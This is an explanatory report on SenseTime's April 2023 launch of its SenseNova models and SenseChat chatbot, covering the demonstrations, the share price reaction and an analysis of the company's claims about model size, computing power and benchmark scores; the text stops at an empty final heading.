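# SenseTime's launch of SenseNova and SenseChat in April 2023

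## The launch event of 10 April 2023

SenseNova (日日新) is a family of artificial intelligence models from SenseTime, a Chinese company that made its name in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, including facial recognition. SenseTime presented SenseNova at its data centre in Shanghai on 10 April 2023, along with SenseChat (商量), a chatbot meant to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Investors had bid up the company's shares in the week before the event. SenseChat opened to the general public on 31 August 2023, after a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

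The models SenseTime presented were foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. A foundation model trained to predict text is called a large language model, and it can answer questions, write and code. SenseChat is the name of both a large language model and the chatbot that runs on it. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Companies often quote the number of parameters as a rough measure of a model's size.

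### SenseTime before the launch

SenseTime began in Hong Kong in 2014, according to its company profile, *元萝卜品牌介绍* (2024). Tang Xiao'ou, an alumnus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded it. By 2023 its software was helping police in China, placing products in films and producing an augmented-reality scene for a Tencent mobile game, according to *Alibaba-backed SenseTime unfurls China’s latest ChatGPT rival*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. In its prospectus the company claimed to be the largest AI software firm in Asia, with 11% of the market. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong in December 2021.

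SenseTime's revenue fell by 19% in 2022, to 3.8 billion yuan, according to Pui in *SenseTime joins chatbot frenzy, as major shareholders say ‘No thanks’*. Its two core businesses did worst, with "smart business" shrinking by 25.2% and "smart cities" by 48.9%. Sales of software for consumer devices and cars grew fast, but from a smaller base. SenseTime blamed the pandemic, during which customers had put off AI spending and city projects and had paid their bills late. The company spent 4.01 billion yuan on research and development that year, more than its revenue. Pui writes that chatbots from Baidu and Alibaba then put SenseTime under pressure to follow, since it billed itself as a pure AI company.

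SenseTime was also under American sanctions. On 9 October 2019, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put 28 organisations on a trade blacklist, which meant that American firms needed a licence to supply them. The US government tied these organisations to the surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in north-western China. Most were police bodies in the region, but the list also included several companies, among them Hikvision, Megvii and SenseTime (WorldECR, 2019). SenseTime was accused of developing facial recognition programs that helped the Chinese government watch Uyghurs.

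SenseTime replied that it was "deeply disappointed", obeyed the law wherever it operated and was working on a code of ethics for AI. By May 2020 the company had taken a harder line. In a statement printed in The Wire China's *Banned But Not Broken* (2020), it denied any involvement in "the so-called repression in Xinjiang" and denied that its technology had ever been used for an unethical purpose. The US Treasury added SenseTime to a separate investment blacklist on 10 December 2021, the month the company listed on the stock market. In its *Company Statement*, SenseTime replied that the accusations were unfounded and rested on a "fundamental misperception".

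The trade blacklist made American components harder to get, and the investment blacklist did the same for American capital. In 2022 the Biden administration went further and restricted sales of AI accelerator chips, which companies use to train large models, to Chinese customers in general. SenseTime was therefore entering a business that depends on these chips at a difficult time. Xu Li, its chairman and chief executive, told the launch audience that the company had enough graphics processors to support SenseNova, according to Silicon UK's *China’s SenseTime Shows AI Chat, Image Tools*. Most of them were Nvidia A100s, according to Zhu (2023), in *商汤发布日日新大模型，助力企业提升 AI应用与创新能力*, a note from the brokerage Huaxi Securities. The 2022 rules covered the A100, so Xu's assurance held for the chips SenseTime already owned but left open where the next generation would come from.

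### The rival launches and the name

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Chinese companies introduced competing products in the spring of 2023. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, went first with Ernie Bot on 16 March. Alibaba, the e-commerce group and a SenseTime shareholder, began inviting people to test its Tongyi Qianwen model on 7 April. SenseTime held its event on 10 April, the day before Alibaba's cloud summit, which focused on Tongyi Qianwen. *MaaS渐成共识 科技公司竞逐AI大模型* (Yang, 2023) reported that Alibaba's chairman, Zhang Yong, promised at the summit to connect every Alibaba product to the model.

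All of these companies were trying to catch up with an American product, and someone at the SenseTime event asked how far behind they were. Chen Yuheng, a co-founder, conceded that there was "a bit of a gap" but said that China could close it quickly. The exchange appears in Xinmin Evening News' *商汤推出“日日新”大模型* (2023), the fullest account of the day by a reporter.

SenseTime called the event a Tech Day and held it on a Monday afternoon in Lingang, a free-trade zone in Shanghai. The data centre there houses SenseCore, the computing infrastructure on which the company trains and runs its models. Some later accounts put the launch on 11 April, probably because the English press release from SenseTime (2023) has that date. The Chinese release, also from SenseTime (2023), and the reporters who were there give the date as 10 April.

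The Chinese name 日日新 means roughly "new every day". It comes from the line 苟日新，日日新，又日新 in the *Great Learning*, a chapter of the Confucian *Book of Rites*. The English release translates the line as "constant renewal, daily renewal, and further renewal". In the *Great Learning*, the line is inscribed on the washbasin of King Tang of Shang, whose name, 商汤, is also SenseTime's Chinese name. Xu said the name reflected his wish for the models to improve daily, both in how quickly new versions came out and in the problems they could handle. By April 2024 the company had reached SenseNova 5.0, its fifth major version, according to SenseTime's *率先完成“云、端、边”全栈布局* (2024). It unveiled SenseNova V6 on 10 April 2025, exactly two years after the first launch, as China Daily's *SenseTime unveils large model SenseNova V6* (2025) reported.

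### The demonstrations

Xu described the launch as the opening of a supermarket for large models. SenseTime introduced a chatbot with several built-in assistants, an image generator, a tool for making digital avatars and two 3D tools. Bloomberg's *China's SenseTime Unveils Latest Challenger to ChatGPT* (2023) noted that Xu presented the chatbot, SenseChat, himself, "with help from staff".

He started SenseChat on a story about a cat catching fish and continued it through several rounds of questions and answers. The rounds mattered because, to continue a story, a model has to use the earlier turns as well as the newest request. SenseChat also wrote an email, according to Ye's Reuters report, *China’s SenseTime unveils new AI products and chatbot*. Xinmin Evening News reports that it was then asked for an advertising slogan for a language model called SenseChat, and wrote a line to the effect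 that with SenseChat language becomes your advantage and opens endless possibilities. The reporter remarked that nobody found this sort of thing surprising any more. It is also an undemanding test, since almost any fluent sentence will pass for a slogan.

Xu gave SenseChat coding requests of the kind a layperson might make, in English or Chinese, and the model turned them into what The Star called "a workable product". He said it could also check, translate and revise existing code. Human programmers then did about 80% of the work in AI development, and Xu expected this to reverse, with AI doing 80% and people directing and polishing the rest. He supported this forecast with figures from SenseTime's own tests of the coding assistant.

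The health assistant impressed the Xinmin reporter most. The user complained of heavy overtime and yellowed eyes, and SenseChat first asked about other symptoms. When the user said that their palms had also been slightly yellow for more than a month, it replied that this might be jaundice and advised them to book a liver function test soon and to rest. Xie and Yao (2023), in *商汤发布“日日新 SenseNova”大模型，表现超预期*, a note from Zheshang Securities, singled out this habit of asking before advising as close to a real consultation. The observation was fair, because many chatbots of the time would immediately answer a vague complaint with a long list of possible causes. The case was an easy test of medical knowledge, though, because yellow eyes are the textbook sign of jaundice. Xu said that related services were already running at two hospitals. SenseTime had developed patient follow-up with Xinhua Hospital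 and online consultations with Jiahui Hospital.

To demonstrate the document reader, a programmer loaded a 24-page PDF of China's patent law. A model given the document can draw on its wording instead of relying on what it retained from training, which should reduce invention. The question was how long a patent application takes and whether that year's rules had changed anything. After a short pause, SenseChat answered that an applicant might obtain the patent within two years at the fastest. Xie and Yao took this as evidence that the model could quickly understand legal provisions. The answer printed in Xinmin Evening News falls short of that, since it gives a length of time but does not address whether the rules had changed. Xu also said at the event that SenseChat could keep its knowledge up to date automatically, and a question about that year's changes would have been a natural chance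 to show this.

That afternoon, the presenters also demonstrated SenseMirage (秒画), the text-to-image platform. They requested pictures of young women in the style of 1980s Hong Kong, and the first results were only passable. They then uploaded 20 photographs of Hong Kong women from that decade, trained the model on them and repeated the request. The new pictures matched the style, and the audience applauded loudly.

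Such a small number of photographs can be enough because the model has already learned from its main training what faces, clothes and streets look like, and the extra pictures only have to shift its output towards one style. Wang Xiaogang, co-founder and chief scientist, compared a large model to a gifted athlete who needs only a hint from the coach, while others need every movement demonstrated. This was the most informative demonstration because the audience could compare the model's output for the same request before and after the extra training. SenseTime also presented the feature as a product that customers could use to train their own image models in the same way. Xie and Yao reported that a picture took two seconds and that users could set the number, resolution and proportions of the images without writing any code.

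SenseAvatar (如影) makes a digital double of a person from five minutes of video. SenseTime promised that the double would have a natural voice and movement, accurate lip-syncing and fluency in several languages. SenseSpace (琼宇) generates large 3D scenes, such as buildings and their surroundings, and SenseThings (格物) generates individual 3D objects in fine detail.

Xu envisioned using all of these together to produce livestreamed sales shows, a large business in Chinese e-commerce. SenseSpace would supply the room, SenseThings the goods and SenseAvatar the presenter, while a language model would write the script, so the broadcast could run around the clock. He suggested that viewers at night might be unable to tell whether the presenter was a real person. SenseTime was still pursuing this idea in December 2025, when its week of product launches included a SenseAvatar "marketing agent" for live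 commerce.

### Live and recorded demonstrations

The obvious comparison was with Baidu's launch of Ernie Bot less than four weeks earlier. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had talked for about 30 minutes over slides and recordings of the chatbot, as Feng and Pan (2023) reported in *Baidu unveils China’s answer to ChatGPT with no live preview*. In the recordings, Ernie Bot answered questions about the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem* and made an image on request. Many people had expected to see it respond in real time. Baidu's shares fell 10% before closing 6.4% down, according to The Standard's *Baidu unveils ChatGPT rival Ernie Bot*, a fall that Taylor (2023), in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*, put at $3 billion of market value. Microsoft and Google had also avoided live demonstrations of their chatbots, but Pui thinks Xu had learned from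 Baidu's reception and made sure that people saw SenseChat working live.

The live demonstration gave the audience good reason to believe that the products were working software and responded fast enough to use. A recording can hide how many attempts were made, how long the model took and whether anyone edited the output. At Lingang, the Xinmin reporter could see the pause before the patent answer and the mediocre first pictures from SenseMirage, both of which an editor would probably have cut.

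A live demonstration run by the vendor is a poor way to measure how often the software made mistakes. SenseTime's staff chose the prompts, and they could have rehearsed them beforehand and shown only the ones that went well. A dozen good answers to chosen questions could come from a model that fails on one in twenty of other people's questions, or on one in three.

When outsiders tested Ernie Bot, they found failures that no company would script into its own presentation. Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*, published within two weeks of the chatbot's launch, reported that Reuters journalists had put their own questions to it and found a good command of Chinese, but also factual errors and a refusal to discuss politics. SenseTime told attendees that they could try its products, according to Ye. But Ye, The Star and Xinmin Evening News describe only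 what SenseTime's own people asked on stage, so their reports don't show how SenseChat handled questions from outsiders.

### Who could use the products

Hardly anyone other than SenseTime's clients could use the products after the event, and the company gave no detailed plan for a release. TechNode's *Chinese AI firm SenseTime releases ChatGPT challenger that gives medical advice* (2023) reported that SenseTime, unlike Baidu and Alibaba, offered no public testing and gave access to government and corporate clients. Baidu had opened Ernie Bot to a limited number of public testers. Alibaba's approach was closer to SenseTime's. According to The Star, its first invitations went to corporate cloud customers, although Yang, a newspaper reporter, had also managed to try Tongyi Qianwen. SenseTime's partners were already testing SenseNova, and Xinmin Evening News understood that business customers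 would remain the main market.

Xu told Cao and Ren, in *Chinese AI firm SenseTime launches ChatGPT rival SenseNova*, that AI bots in China would develop quickly in sales between businesses before consumer companies took them up. He said SenseTime still had to improve its technology and adjust its services to make money from the bots, and he named e-commerce operators and video-game developers as possible clients. This order suited SenseTime because it already sold most of its software to companies and city governments, while Baidu could put a chatbot into its search engine and Alibaba into its shopping sites.

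SenseTime offered these customers "model as a service", a phrase that Yang heard from nearly every Chinese company launching a model that spring. A client could send requests to SenseNova through a programming interface and use the answers in its own software. It could also pay SenseTime to train a model on the client's data or to run a finished model.

Another service was automatic data labelling. Older AI systems, each made for a single task such as spotting one kind of defect, learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled by hand. A large model that has learned the task can label the examples itself, and the client then uses them to train a small, cheap system for everyday work. SenseTime had years of computer vision contracts behind it, and this service was perhaps the closest of the day's announcements to what its customers already bought.

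## The share price before and after the launch

The Hong Kong stock market was closed for Easter Monday on 10 April 2023, the day of the launch, so investors could not trade on it until 11 April. The Star reported that the shares had already gained about 25% since news of the event surfaced on social media. On 11 April they rose steeply, then lost all of that day's gain and closed slightly down. Two weeks after the launch, they were cheaper than before the news came out.

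The stock had been volatile since it listed in December 2021 at HK$3.85. According to the brokerage uSMART (2023), it peaked at HK$9.70, fell almost 47% on one day in June 2022 and hit a low of about HK$1.10 that October. Enthusiasm for AI then helped it recover, and at one point in early 2023 it was up 50% for the year.

### The 11% surge

Kwok wrote in the Reuters report *Shares of China’s SenseTime jump after it unveils new AI products* that the stock had "surged as much as 11%" on 11 April to HK$3.70, still below the listing price. Pui reports that it then fell by nearly 6% before closing at HK$3.30, down 0.9% on the day.

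Both reports imply a previous close of about HK$3.33, since HK$3.70 was a rise of 11.1% (3.70 ÷ 1.111) and HK$3.30 was a fall of 0.9% (3.30 ÷ 0.991). If HK$3.33 was the end of a 25% rise, the shares had cost about HK$2.66 before news of the event spread (3.33 ÷ 1.25). The HK$2.66 estimate is less precise because The Star rounded the percentage and gave no starting date.

Kwok's report was accurate, but "as much as" refers to the highest price so far that day, and news agencies publish such reports while the market is still open. By lunchtime SenseTime's shares were no longer up by a tenth, and anyone who had bought at HK$3.70 had lost almost 11% by the close.

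Gelonghui's *港股午評* (2023), a midday market report, reported that SenseTime was down nearly 4% after opening higher. The Hang Seng Tech index, which tracks large technology companies in Hong Kong, was down 0.99%, and the broader Hang Seng index was up 0.07%. SenseTime was therefore about three percentage points behind the technology index, though Baidu had fallen further, by 7%. SenseTime recovered most of its loss in the afternoon.

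The larger fall came over the following days. The stock closed at HK$2.80 on 17 April, according to uSMART. It closed at HK$2.48 on a Monday that must have been 24 April, judging by the other events Pui mentions.

| Date in 2023 | Price | Compared with the last close before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Before news of the event | about HK$2.66 | −20% |
| 6 April, close | about HK$3.33 | |
| 11 April, high | HK$3.70 | +11% |
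| 11 April, close | HK$3.30 | −1% |
| 17 April, close | HK$2.80 | −16% |
| 24 April, close | HK$2.48 | −26% |

SenseTime's shares fell by about 26% from their last close before the launch, which left them roughly 7% below their price before the earlier rise of about 25%. A fall of 20% would have cancelled that rise, because the fall starts from the higher price.

### Why the gain did not last

The simplest explanation is that investors had already priced in the launch. They had bought shares because they expected SenseTime to present a rival to ChatGPT, so when it did, they had no new reason to pay more, and those who had bought for a quick profit had a reason to sell. The 25% rise beforehand fits this explanation well, as does uSMART's account that investors had expected the launch to extend the rally but were unimpressed by it. SenseTime also announced no detailed release plan, so investors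 had little on which to base a profit forecast. Marvin Chen, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, warned in The Star that AI might take a while to make money for Chinese technology companies.

This explanation fits 11 April better than the two weeks after it. If traders were only reversing a bet on the launch, the price should have returned to about HK$2.66, but it fell below that.

Some of the extra fall probably came from a wider loss of enthusiasm for chatbot stocks. Reuters' *China stocks fall as Chatbot-related companies slump* (2023) reported on 13 April that falling chatbot shares, which speculators had driven up, were dragging down the mainland Chinese market. The mainland's main index fell 0.7% that day, while Hong Kong's Hang Seng rose 0.2%. This evidence is indirect because the report covers mainland shares and SenseTime trades in Hong Kong, but the same speculation had lifted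 both.

#### Sales by SoftBank and Alibaba

Pui suggests that sales by two of SenseTime's biggest shareholders were another cause. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, sold 50 million shares on 6 April, the last trading day before the launch, reducing its holding from 14.14% to 13.95%. Alibaba sold 40 million on 11 April, reducing its holding from 8.04% to 7.88%. SenseTalent, which SenseTime's employees own, sold 5.08 million the same day.

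These sales were small for a company of SenseTime's size. uSMART gives average prices of HK$2.77 for SoftBank and HK$3.452 for Alibaba, so each sale raised about HK$138 million. Together they came to roughly 0.3% of SenseTime's market value, which was about HK$94 billion on 17 April. The added supply of shares alone seems unlikely to have pushed the price down by a quarter.

Alibaba's sale could have hurt the share price more as a signal, because other investors may wonder what a big shareholder knows. But Hong Kong gives large shareholders three business days to report a sale of this kind, so most traders probably didn't know about it while the price was reversing on 11 April. News of the sale is a more plausible cause of the slide later that week.

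Alibaba's average price was above both the previous close and that day's close, so it must have sold mostly while the shares were still up. SoftBank's price of HK$2.77 was about 17% below the close that Kwok's and Pui's figures imply for the same day. Either the shares climbed sharply after SoftBank sold, or SoftBank had agreed the price with its buyers earlier. Neither Pui nor uSMART explains the gap.

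Both shareholders had been selling for months, so their sales are weaker evidence of what they thought of SenseChat. Alibaba had sold 80 million shares in November 2022 at only HK$1.82 each. Liao (2023), in *Japan’s SoftBank Continues to Pare Stake in Chinese AI Giant SenseTime*, reported that SoftBank had reduced its holding three times in the 10 months to March, when it was trying to raise cash after record losses. Curtis Yeung, an analyst at the brokerage UOB Kay Hian, told Pui that early backers had earned little since the listing and unsurprisingly wanted some money out. He expected more sales.

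#### The 2022 results

SenseTime's results for 2022 gave investors good reasons to be nervous. Its net loss fell 64.5% to 6.09 billion yuan, but its adjusted loss, which excludes items the company does not treat as part of its normal business, more than tripled to 4.74 billion yuan. That was more than half of its adjusted losses over five years.

Customers were also paying more slowly. SenseTime took an average of 494 days to collect a bill in 2022, up from 319 the year before, and the amount customers had owed for more than three years rose from 101 million yuan to 630 million. The company's operations used 3.09 billion yuan of cash. It had 7.96 billion yuan left at the end of the year, less than half of what it had at the start, and Pui estimated that this might last two years or less at the current rate of spending. A company in that position has to find money for large AI models, and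 one obvious way is to issue new shares.

The results can't explain the timing, though, because SenseTime published them in late March, before the shares rose. They better explain why so few people wanted to hold the stock once the excitement had passed. Wen, an analyst at the brokerage KGI Asia, made a similar argument in *Not quite closure Alibaba exit leaves questions for SenseTime*, a later Bamboo Works article about Alibaba selling its stake in the company. Wen thought the AI products had failed to lift the share price because investors were worried about falling revenue, unpaid bills and continuing losses.

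Stockbrokers were more optimistic. According to uSMART, the investment bank CICC raised its target price for SenseTime to HK$4.30 because it expected large models to eventually make money in several ways. The target was more than 50% above the share price of HK$2.80.

#### The draft AI rules

China's internet regulator published its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April (Han Kun Law Offices, 2023), the same day that SenseTime's shares reversed. New restrictions on chatbots would be an obvious reason to sell shares in companies that make them. Baidu's 7% fall that morning fits this explanation, but Alibaba was up about 1% even though it was also launching a chatbot that day.

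This explanation has the least support. Pui, uSMART and Gelonghui do not mention the draft when they discuss SenseTime's fall. The Star had written the day before that Beijing was planning such rules and that clearer rules might help SenseTime. A proper test would require the time the regulator published the draft and minute-by-minute share prices.

### August 2023 and April 2024

SenseTime's shares rose again on 31 August 2023, when SenseChat opened to the public. They gained as much as 7.3%, and Baidu's as much as 4.8%, according to Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023). These are also highs during the day, so the gains at the close may have been smaller.

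In April SenseTime had shown investors a product they were expecting, whereas in August the regulator removed an obstacle to offering it to the public. Thomas Chong, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, called the decision "a positive surprise" for investors, although he was writing about Baidu.

The shares reacted much more strongly to SenseNova 5.0, which SenseTime presented on 23 April 2024. The company claimed that it matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Bloomberg's *SenseTime Halts Trading in Hong Kong After 36% Stock Surge* (2024) reported that the shares rose by as much as 36% the next day, their biggest gain in more than two years, before SenseTime suspended trading. The general market explains very little of this rise, because the Hang Seng index was up by only about 1% that morning, according to Investing.com's *Chinese AI unicorn SenseTime rallies 30% on new model launch*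 (2024).

The share price was HK$0.80 when trading stopped, up 31.1%, according to Liu (2024), in *SenseTime Leaps After Chinese AI Firm Releases Updated LLM*. That implies a previous close of about HK$0.61 and a rise of about 19 Hong Kong cents a share, compared with 37 cents for the brief 11% rise in April 2023. Even after the surge, the share price was less than a third of its low point two weeks after the first launch.

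Liu writes that the stock had lost 84% of its value in the year before the surge. The loss was about 75% from the price of HK$2.48 that Pui gives. The 84% figure roughly matches the fall from HK$3.70, the high on the day after the SenseNova launch.

Low expectations may have helped in 2024, since the shares had been falling for a year, whereas they had risen for a week before the 2023 launch. SenseTime's revenue from generative AI had also tripled in 2023 to 1.2 billion yuan, although Pandaily's *SenseTime Halted Trading on HKEX, Following a 31.15% Surge in Stock Price* puts its total revenue at 3.41 billion yuan, less than in 2022.

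### Results and share price in 2026

SenseTime's business has grown considerably since then. For the first half of 2026, SenseTime (2026) reported revenue of 2.91 billion yuan, up 23.4%, with nearly 80% of it from generative AI. It also reported a net profit of 620 million yuan, its first since listing. The profit depended on a rise in the value of its investments in other AI companies. SenseTime still made an adjusted loss of 390 million yuan, about a third of its loss a year earlier.

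SenseTime's share price has not risen with its revenue. The stock closed at HK$1.055 on 18 November 2026, after hitting a one-year low, according to 证券时报e公司's *商汤前三季度收入增长30.4%，生成式AI提速* (2026). That evening SenseTime announced revenue of 3.79 billion yuan for the first nine months of the year, almost as much as in all of 2022. Two days later the shares fell as low as HK$0.99 during a sell-off in software stocks, according to 东方财富网's *商汤-W(00020)早盘跌超6% 软件服务板块走弱* (2026).

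At HK$1.055, a share cost 68% less than just before the 2023 launch. SenseTime's total value has probably fallen by less, because it has issued new shares to raise money. The company was worth more than HK$65 billion in August 2026, according to 新华财经's *上市来首次盈利！商汤盘中股价大涨逾10%* (2026), compared with HK$94 billion a week after the launch.

New model releases still move the share price for a few hours. When SenseTime released SenseNova 6.8 Flash in early November 2026, the shares rose by as much as 8.1% to HK$1.20, then fell back to HK$1.16 the same afternoon, according to 信報財經新聞's *異動股丨商湯曾升8% 發布SenseNova 6.8 Flash*. On 18 November, they closed about 5% below their price before the release.

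## What SenseTime claimed for its models

SenseTime gave figures for the size of its models, the computing power behind them and how well they wrote code. Almost all of these came from the company itself, and outsiders could check very little in April 2023 because few of them had access to the models. Some claims became easier to judge later that year, when SenseTime and its research partners published more detail.

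### Number of parameters

Wang Xiaogang said SenseChat had more than 100 billion parameters, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. In its English press release, SenseTime wrote "hundreds of billions", which most readers would take to mean at least 200 billion. The brokerage note by Xie and Yao has the only exact figure, 180 billion.

Translation explains most of the gap. SenseTime's Chinese release (2023) used the phrase 千億級 (千亿级 in simplified characters), which the English version translated as a plural. 亿 means 100 million, and 千亿 is a thousand of those, or 100 billion. The suffix 级 means "class", so the phrase describes a model on the order of 100 billion parameters, and 180 billion fits that description.

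In July, SenseTime (2023) again claimed "hundreds of billions" of parameters, this time for SenseChat 2.0. It had based that version on InternLM (书生·浦语), a language model it developed with Shanghai AI Laboratory and three universities. InternLM had 104 billion parameters, according to SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2023* (2023). If the April model had 180 billion, its replacement was about 42% smaller. A smaller model is not necessarily worse, because performance also depends on training data and method.

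To check a model's parameter count, an outsider needs its files or at least a description of its design. The InternLM Team's *InternLM* (2023) describes a model with 82 layers and a width of 10,240, meaning that it represents each piece of text as a list of 10,240 numbers. A standard estimate for this kind of model, 12 × layers × width², gives about 103 billion of the claimed 104 billion parameters, and the vocabulary accounts for most of the rest. The 104 billion figure is therefore consistent with that design, whereas the only support for the 180 billion figure for the first SenseChat is SenseTime's own statement.

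Xie and Yao also reported that SenseTime's models had 500 billion parameters combined, with a target of a trillion by the end of the year. TechNode gives 32 billion for the vision model and 1 billion for the image generator. Together with SenseChat's 180 billion, that accounts for 213 billion of the total. The combined total is a poor measure of any one model's quality.

### Computing power

SenseTime claimed that SenseCore had 27,000 graphics processors with a combined output of 5,000 petaflops, an average of about 0.185 petaflops per processor. One petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.

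Neither the English nor the Chinese release gives the numerical precision, meaning how many bits the chips use for each number. AI chips work much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, so the total computing power given for the same data centre can vary greatly with the precision. An outsider would need the precision, a list of the chips, and ideally a timed run on the machines to check the claim.

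The InternLM report gives a training speed of 203.6 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each of 1,024 processors running the team's software. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so with 104 billion parameters, each processor was doing about 127 trillion calculations per second, or 127 teraflops (6 × 104 billion × 203.6). This is believable for chips whose theoretical maximum averages 185 teraflops, because training never reaches the maximum. At that speed, training on InternLM's 1.6 trillion tokens would take about 89 days.

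Xie and Yao write that SenseCore could train up to 20 models of the 100-billion class at once. That would leave 1,350 processors for each model, more than the InternLM team needed for its test. These figures all come from SenseTime or its partners, but they are consistent with one another.

SenseCore kept growing despite the American chip restrictions. SenseTime reported about 30,000 processors and 6,000 petaflops of computing power in August 2023, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *SenseTime achieving more quantum AI leaps* (2024) put its computing power above 12,000 petaflops the following May.

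### The coding score

According to Xie and Yao, SenseTime said its coding assistant solved 40.2% of the problems in HumanEval on the first attempt. The company said this beat the score Microsoft had published for Copilot, the coding assistant from its subsidiary GitHub.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval and OpenAI's Codex model. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, written by hand so that the solutions would not already be online. For each problem, a model gets the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The model writes the rest, and its answer counts only if it passes all of the problem's automated tests, of which there are 7.7 on average.

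The first-attempt score is called pass@1. Chen and colleagues generated *n* answers to each problem, counted the *c* correct ones and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers would pass:

pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to *c/n*, the share of answers that were correct. A tester can also generate one answer per problem and count the successes. SenseTime's score of 40.2% fits this simpler method, since it equals 66 of 164 problems solved, while 65 would give 39.6% and 67 would give 40.9%.

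| Model | First-attempt score on HumanEval |
|---|---|
| InternLM, June 2023 | 28.1% |
| Codex, 2021 | 28.8% |
| OpenAI's code-cushman-001 | 33.5% |
| Codex-S, 2021 | 37.7% |
| **SenseTime's coding assistant, April 2023** | **40.2%** |
| InternLM-code, June 2023 | 45.7% |
| OpenAI's code-davinci-002 | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% |

The scores for code-cushman-001 and code-davinci-002 are from *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023), and those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are from OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023.

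SenseTime's assistant beat the original Codex by about 19 problems. Its lead over Codex-S, a version with extra training on self-contained functions, was only about four problems, which could easily be luck on a test of this size. Neither result settles the comparison with Copilot, because Chen and colleagues say that Copilot ran on a separate production version of Codex. Copilot's 2021 technology was also easy to beat by April 2023. GPT-4, released the month before, could solve about 110 of the problems, compared with 66 for SenseTime's assistant.

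Public tests also become less reliable with age. Chen and colleagues posted the problems on GitHub, where many developers collect training data, so later models may have been trained on the answers. New problems would better test models released after 2021.

### Programmers, hospitals and data labelling

SenseTime also said that the coding assistant made the company's own programmers 62% more efficient. Xie and Yao repeat this figure without explaining what SenseTime measured. It may have measured how long tasks took or how much code the programmers wrote, though measuring the amount of code would count bad code as progress. A convincing test would give the assistant to a random half of a group of programmers and compare how long each half took to produce working software.

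The hospital claim is easier to check because SenseTime named the hospitals. Xu mentioned two at the launch, and SenseTime's *2023中期业绩简报* (2023), a set of slides for investors, lists two more alongside the company's medical model: Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai and West China Hospital in Chengdu. Any of the four could confirm whether it uses the software. Testing whether the software gives patients good advice would require comparing it with doctors on real cases.

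SenseTime promised in its press release that automatic data labelling would be nearly a hundred times as efficient as labelling by hand. This is plausible if it refers to speed, since a computer can label images far faster than a person can. But the release does not give the error rate or the time people spend correcting wrong labels, which customers also need to know.

### InternLM and the comparison with GPT-4

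SenseTime released SenseChat 1.0 in April 2023 and InternLM in June, then launched SenseChat 2.0, which was based on InternLM, in early July. In August it finished training InternLM-123B, a larger version with 123 billion parameters, which it planned to use for SenseChat 3.0 in September. InternLM-123B's scores are therefore not evidence of how well the chatbot Xu demonstrated in April performed.

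*SenseTime's large language model service open for registration* (Ma, 2023) reported SenseTime's claim that InternLM-123B had beaten GPT-4 in 12 tests, but did not give the total number of tests. According to its interim results, SenseTime ran 51 sets of tests with 300,000 questions altogether and listed the scores for 20 of the sets. InternLM-123B was ahead of GPT-4 in 12 of those 20.

Five of the 12 wins were by less than one percentage point. InternLM-123B did best in reading comprehension, where it won all five tests, and in questions about everyday situations. GPT-4 won by about 10 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and by 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

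Two of InternLM's biggest wins over GPT-4, each by more than 20 points, were on the reading tests LAMBADA and CMRC. These results are a little suspicious because Meta's LLaMA-2-70B also beat GPT-4 on both, though it trailed GPT-4 on the other 18 tests. GPT-4 may have lost points on the two reading tests because of the format of its answers.

Based on its results, SenseTime ranked InternLM-123B "second in the world". Its list included only three models from other companies: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-70B. It left out Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2, which both appear elsewhere in the investor slides. SenseTime also describes surpassing GPT-4 as a research goal in the slides, and that reflects the scores more fairly than the headline about 12 tests.

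The smaller InternLM raises another problem. SenseTime called it the first Chinese base model to surpass GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The June report supports this on several exams, but in SenseTime's August list the same model beats ChatGPT in only seven of the 20 tests. Its scores had mostly fallen since June:

| Test | InternLM-104B, June | InternLM-104B, August | InternLM-123B | ChatGPT, August | GPT-4, August |
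|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 67.2 | 64.3 | 72.9 | 69.1 | 83.0 |
| AGIEval (entrance and professional exams) | 49.2 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 39.9 | 55.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 62.7 | 54.4 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 69.9 |
| RACE, high school (reading) | 88.9 | 79.2 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 62.9 | 52.7 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 91.4 |

The August scores may be lower because the InternLM team tested a version with extra training in following instructions, while SenseTime may have used the plain model. Different prompts could also have changed the scores. Either way, the lower August scores make the gain from moving to 123 billion parameters look larger than the June scores would. The comparison with ChatGPT is stronger evidence for InternLM-123B, which beat ChatGPT in 19 of the 20 tests.

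The InternLM team was more modest in comparing its model with GPT-4, writing in June that there was "still a significant gap", partly because InternLM could handle only about 2,000 tokens at a time, compared with 32,000 for GPT-4. A month later SenseTime announced, without explaining how, that SenseChat 2.0 had overcome the limits on input length. The company may have increased the amount of text the model could take in at once, or added software that splits up long documents.

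### Tests by outsiders

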